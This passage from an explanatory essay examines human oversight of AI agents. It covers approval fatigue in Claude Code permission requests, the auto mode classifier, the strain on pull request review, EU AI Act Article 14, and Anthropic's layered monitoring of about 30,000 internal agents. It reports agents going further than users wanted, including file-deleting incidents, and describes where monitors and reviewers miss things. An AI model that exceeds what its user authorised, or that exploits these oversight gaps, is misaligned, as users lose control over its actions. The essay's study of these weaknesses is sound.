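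The improvement in the share of cancers found is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031, according to epocrates, a medical reference service). The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from sending women with high scores to two readers and how much from the marks on the images. The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the government funded the trial, according to the published abstract, so the results don't depend on data from the company selling the software.

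Other fields should be careful about copying the design. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial supports reducing two readings to one, but it did not test removing the radiologist altogether. Screening programmes also find out which cancers they missed, whereas an employer may never learn that its software wrongly rejected a good applicant.

A risk score's success with mammograms is no reason to trust a new score for AI agents' actions. Radiologists do much the same task for every woman, and nobody is trying to trick the software, whereas an agent may get an unfamiliar task every hour and read web pages that contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Each new score would need its own trial, or at least a random audit.

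### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's software for writing and running code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it run without asking. New users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

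Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in. This may be sensible, since a person who no longer reads every command has more time to follow what the agent is trying to do.

These results could have less encouraging explanations. Someone who approves each step can correct the agent by refusing permission, so the extra interruptions may only replace refusals. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction, and people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session. Anthropic could follow whole sessions because the data came from its own product, but the data cover one kind of agent and don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

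### Measuring approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many mostly harmless requests in a row. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%, so these percentages don't prove fatigue. A proper test needs a request that the reviewer should refuse. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

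Only 13.6% refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses an AI model to approve or block actions in place of the user. The table combines the published results.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

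Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the commands. If the tired testers had also checked every command, that share would have risen only to 89.6%, because they caught 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed.

Under the review rule, this fatigue can make a request not worth making. Suppose a command has a 1% chance of causing $5,000 of damage, and reading it properly takes $4 of the user's time. If the user detects 17% of dangerous commands, the check is worth $8.50. At 5%, it is worth only $2.50, which is less than the time it takes. Each harmless request uses some of the user's time and may also make them less likely to notice a dangerous one later.

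The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work, since the testers had no files of their own to lose. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain the fall from 17% to 5%. A better test would vary the number of earlier requests at random.

Anthropic collected all these figures and has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. In its other evidence from real use, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Those percentages cover only sessions that a safety system had flagged. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

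Auto mode also did less well on a smaller but more realistic test. Anthropic reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the AI model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes systems.

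*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and also found signs of this problem. Weak user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had turned off permission requests, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Like accident reports, these cases don't show how often people approve such requests without harm.

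The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful with familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when short of time. A company that sees an employee approve the same action 40 times shouldn't assume that the employee trusts it.

### Approving plans instead of commands

Some tools ask people to approve a plan before the agent starts, so people get fewer requests with more information in each. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval requests show only a single line of code, the least informative form for the user.

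People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests, though many of those who rejected a plan may have wanted something different rather than found an error. An agent can also take a bad step while following a good plan. A user who approves a plan to tidy up a project hasn't necessarily agreed to delete its history, so the most dangerous actions still need their own check.

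### What happened when developers produced twice as much

Software companies have long had developers review each other's changes, called pull requests, before using them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

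The company's total number of pull requests rose even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
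| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

There were later 310 pull requests for every 100 before. Of these, the number without any human review rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. A manager who counted comments could therefore have concluded that review was improving.

The review rule predicts this when output grows faster than the capacity to check it, but fatigue wasn't the only cause. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through automated review and approval. A reviewer may also read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

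He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. That is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but developers reverse a change only after noticing a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, and none of the researchers worked there. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so others may see smaller changes.

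Public software projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) used public records from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person using AI received no explicit review before they were closed.

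### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, which is close to automation complacency.

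When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, Article 14 of the EU AI Act normally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. It sets no staffing ratio, review rate or minimum time per decision for other systems. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

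This flexibility makes sense because a fixed review rate that suits medical images could be useless for a system that controls a power grid. But a company could nominally comply by giving one employee a stop button and 2,000 decisions to review each day. Whether that counts as effective oversight will probably depend on how regulators and courts interpret "effective". They could ask for the results of random audits, or for the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

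Many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety law covers. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the change had entered into force. A coding agent isn't normally high-risk unless someone uses it for one of these purposes, so most of the agents described here fall outside Article 14.

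### Can people still supervise at this scale?

One argument is that human review of AI becomes nominal once there is enough work to review. For example, Anthropic's research operation had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system looks for problems afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and around 50 a week reach a person.

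KultureGeek's *Claude dirige déjà 26 % de la recherche d'Anthropic* adds that the second system flags one or two exchanges in every thousand. A person therefore sees about one exchange in every one to two million. KultureGeek notes that a low rate of blocked actions doesn't prove the agents behave well, since the rate depends on how well the monitor recognises danger.

People may defer to an agent even when they have time to think. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked through a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts picked that option 86% of the time. With two options and no influence from the agent, the figure would have been about 50%. There was often more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts weren't necessarily wrong, but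 they had less influence on the result than you would expect of professional analysts.

People don't need to review everything if they choose well what to review and can slow the system down. The Swedish trial supports selective review, because radiologists did 44% less reading without a clear loss of safety. But selective review fails when the work keeps growing and nobody can slow it down.

Slowing down may reduce output less than it seems. Suppose the company that He and colleagues studied had done the same number of human reviews after output rose, but had kept its human review rate at 89% and delayed the remaining changes. It could have handled about 237 pull requests for every 100 before, instead of 310. If it had kept the share with a written comment at 39%, it could have handled about 167. Both are still large increases. The calculation ignores the work that developers would have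 done while waiting, and managers who have promised to double output may not accept even a small delay.

Selective review also depends on the monitor that chooses what people check. If the monitor and the agent use similar AI models, they may miss the same problems. Anthropic reduces one risk by withholding the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier, so that a persuasive explanation can't lead it to approve an action. But this doesn't help if the classifier misjudges the action itself. Random checks can reveal common mistakes of this kind, but guarding against rare and irreversible ones requires fixed limits on what the agent can do.

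The reply is therefore convincing for work that can wait and whose errors are eventually found, such as most software changes. It is much less convincing for actions that take effect within seconds, because a human decision is only useful before the agent starts.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish figures on how well they oversee their agents. Outsiders could better judge whether reviewers have any real influence if companies also published how often reviewers catch planted errors and, as with robotaxis, how long agents had to wait for a reviewer at the busiest time. If a company's output triples and its agents never wait, its reviewers probably can't slow the agents down.
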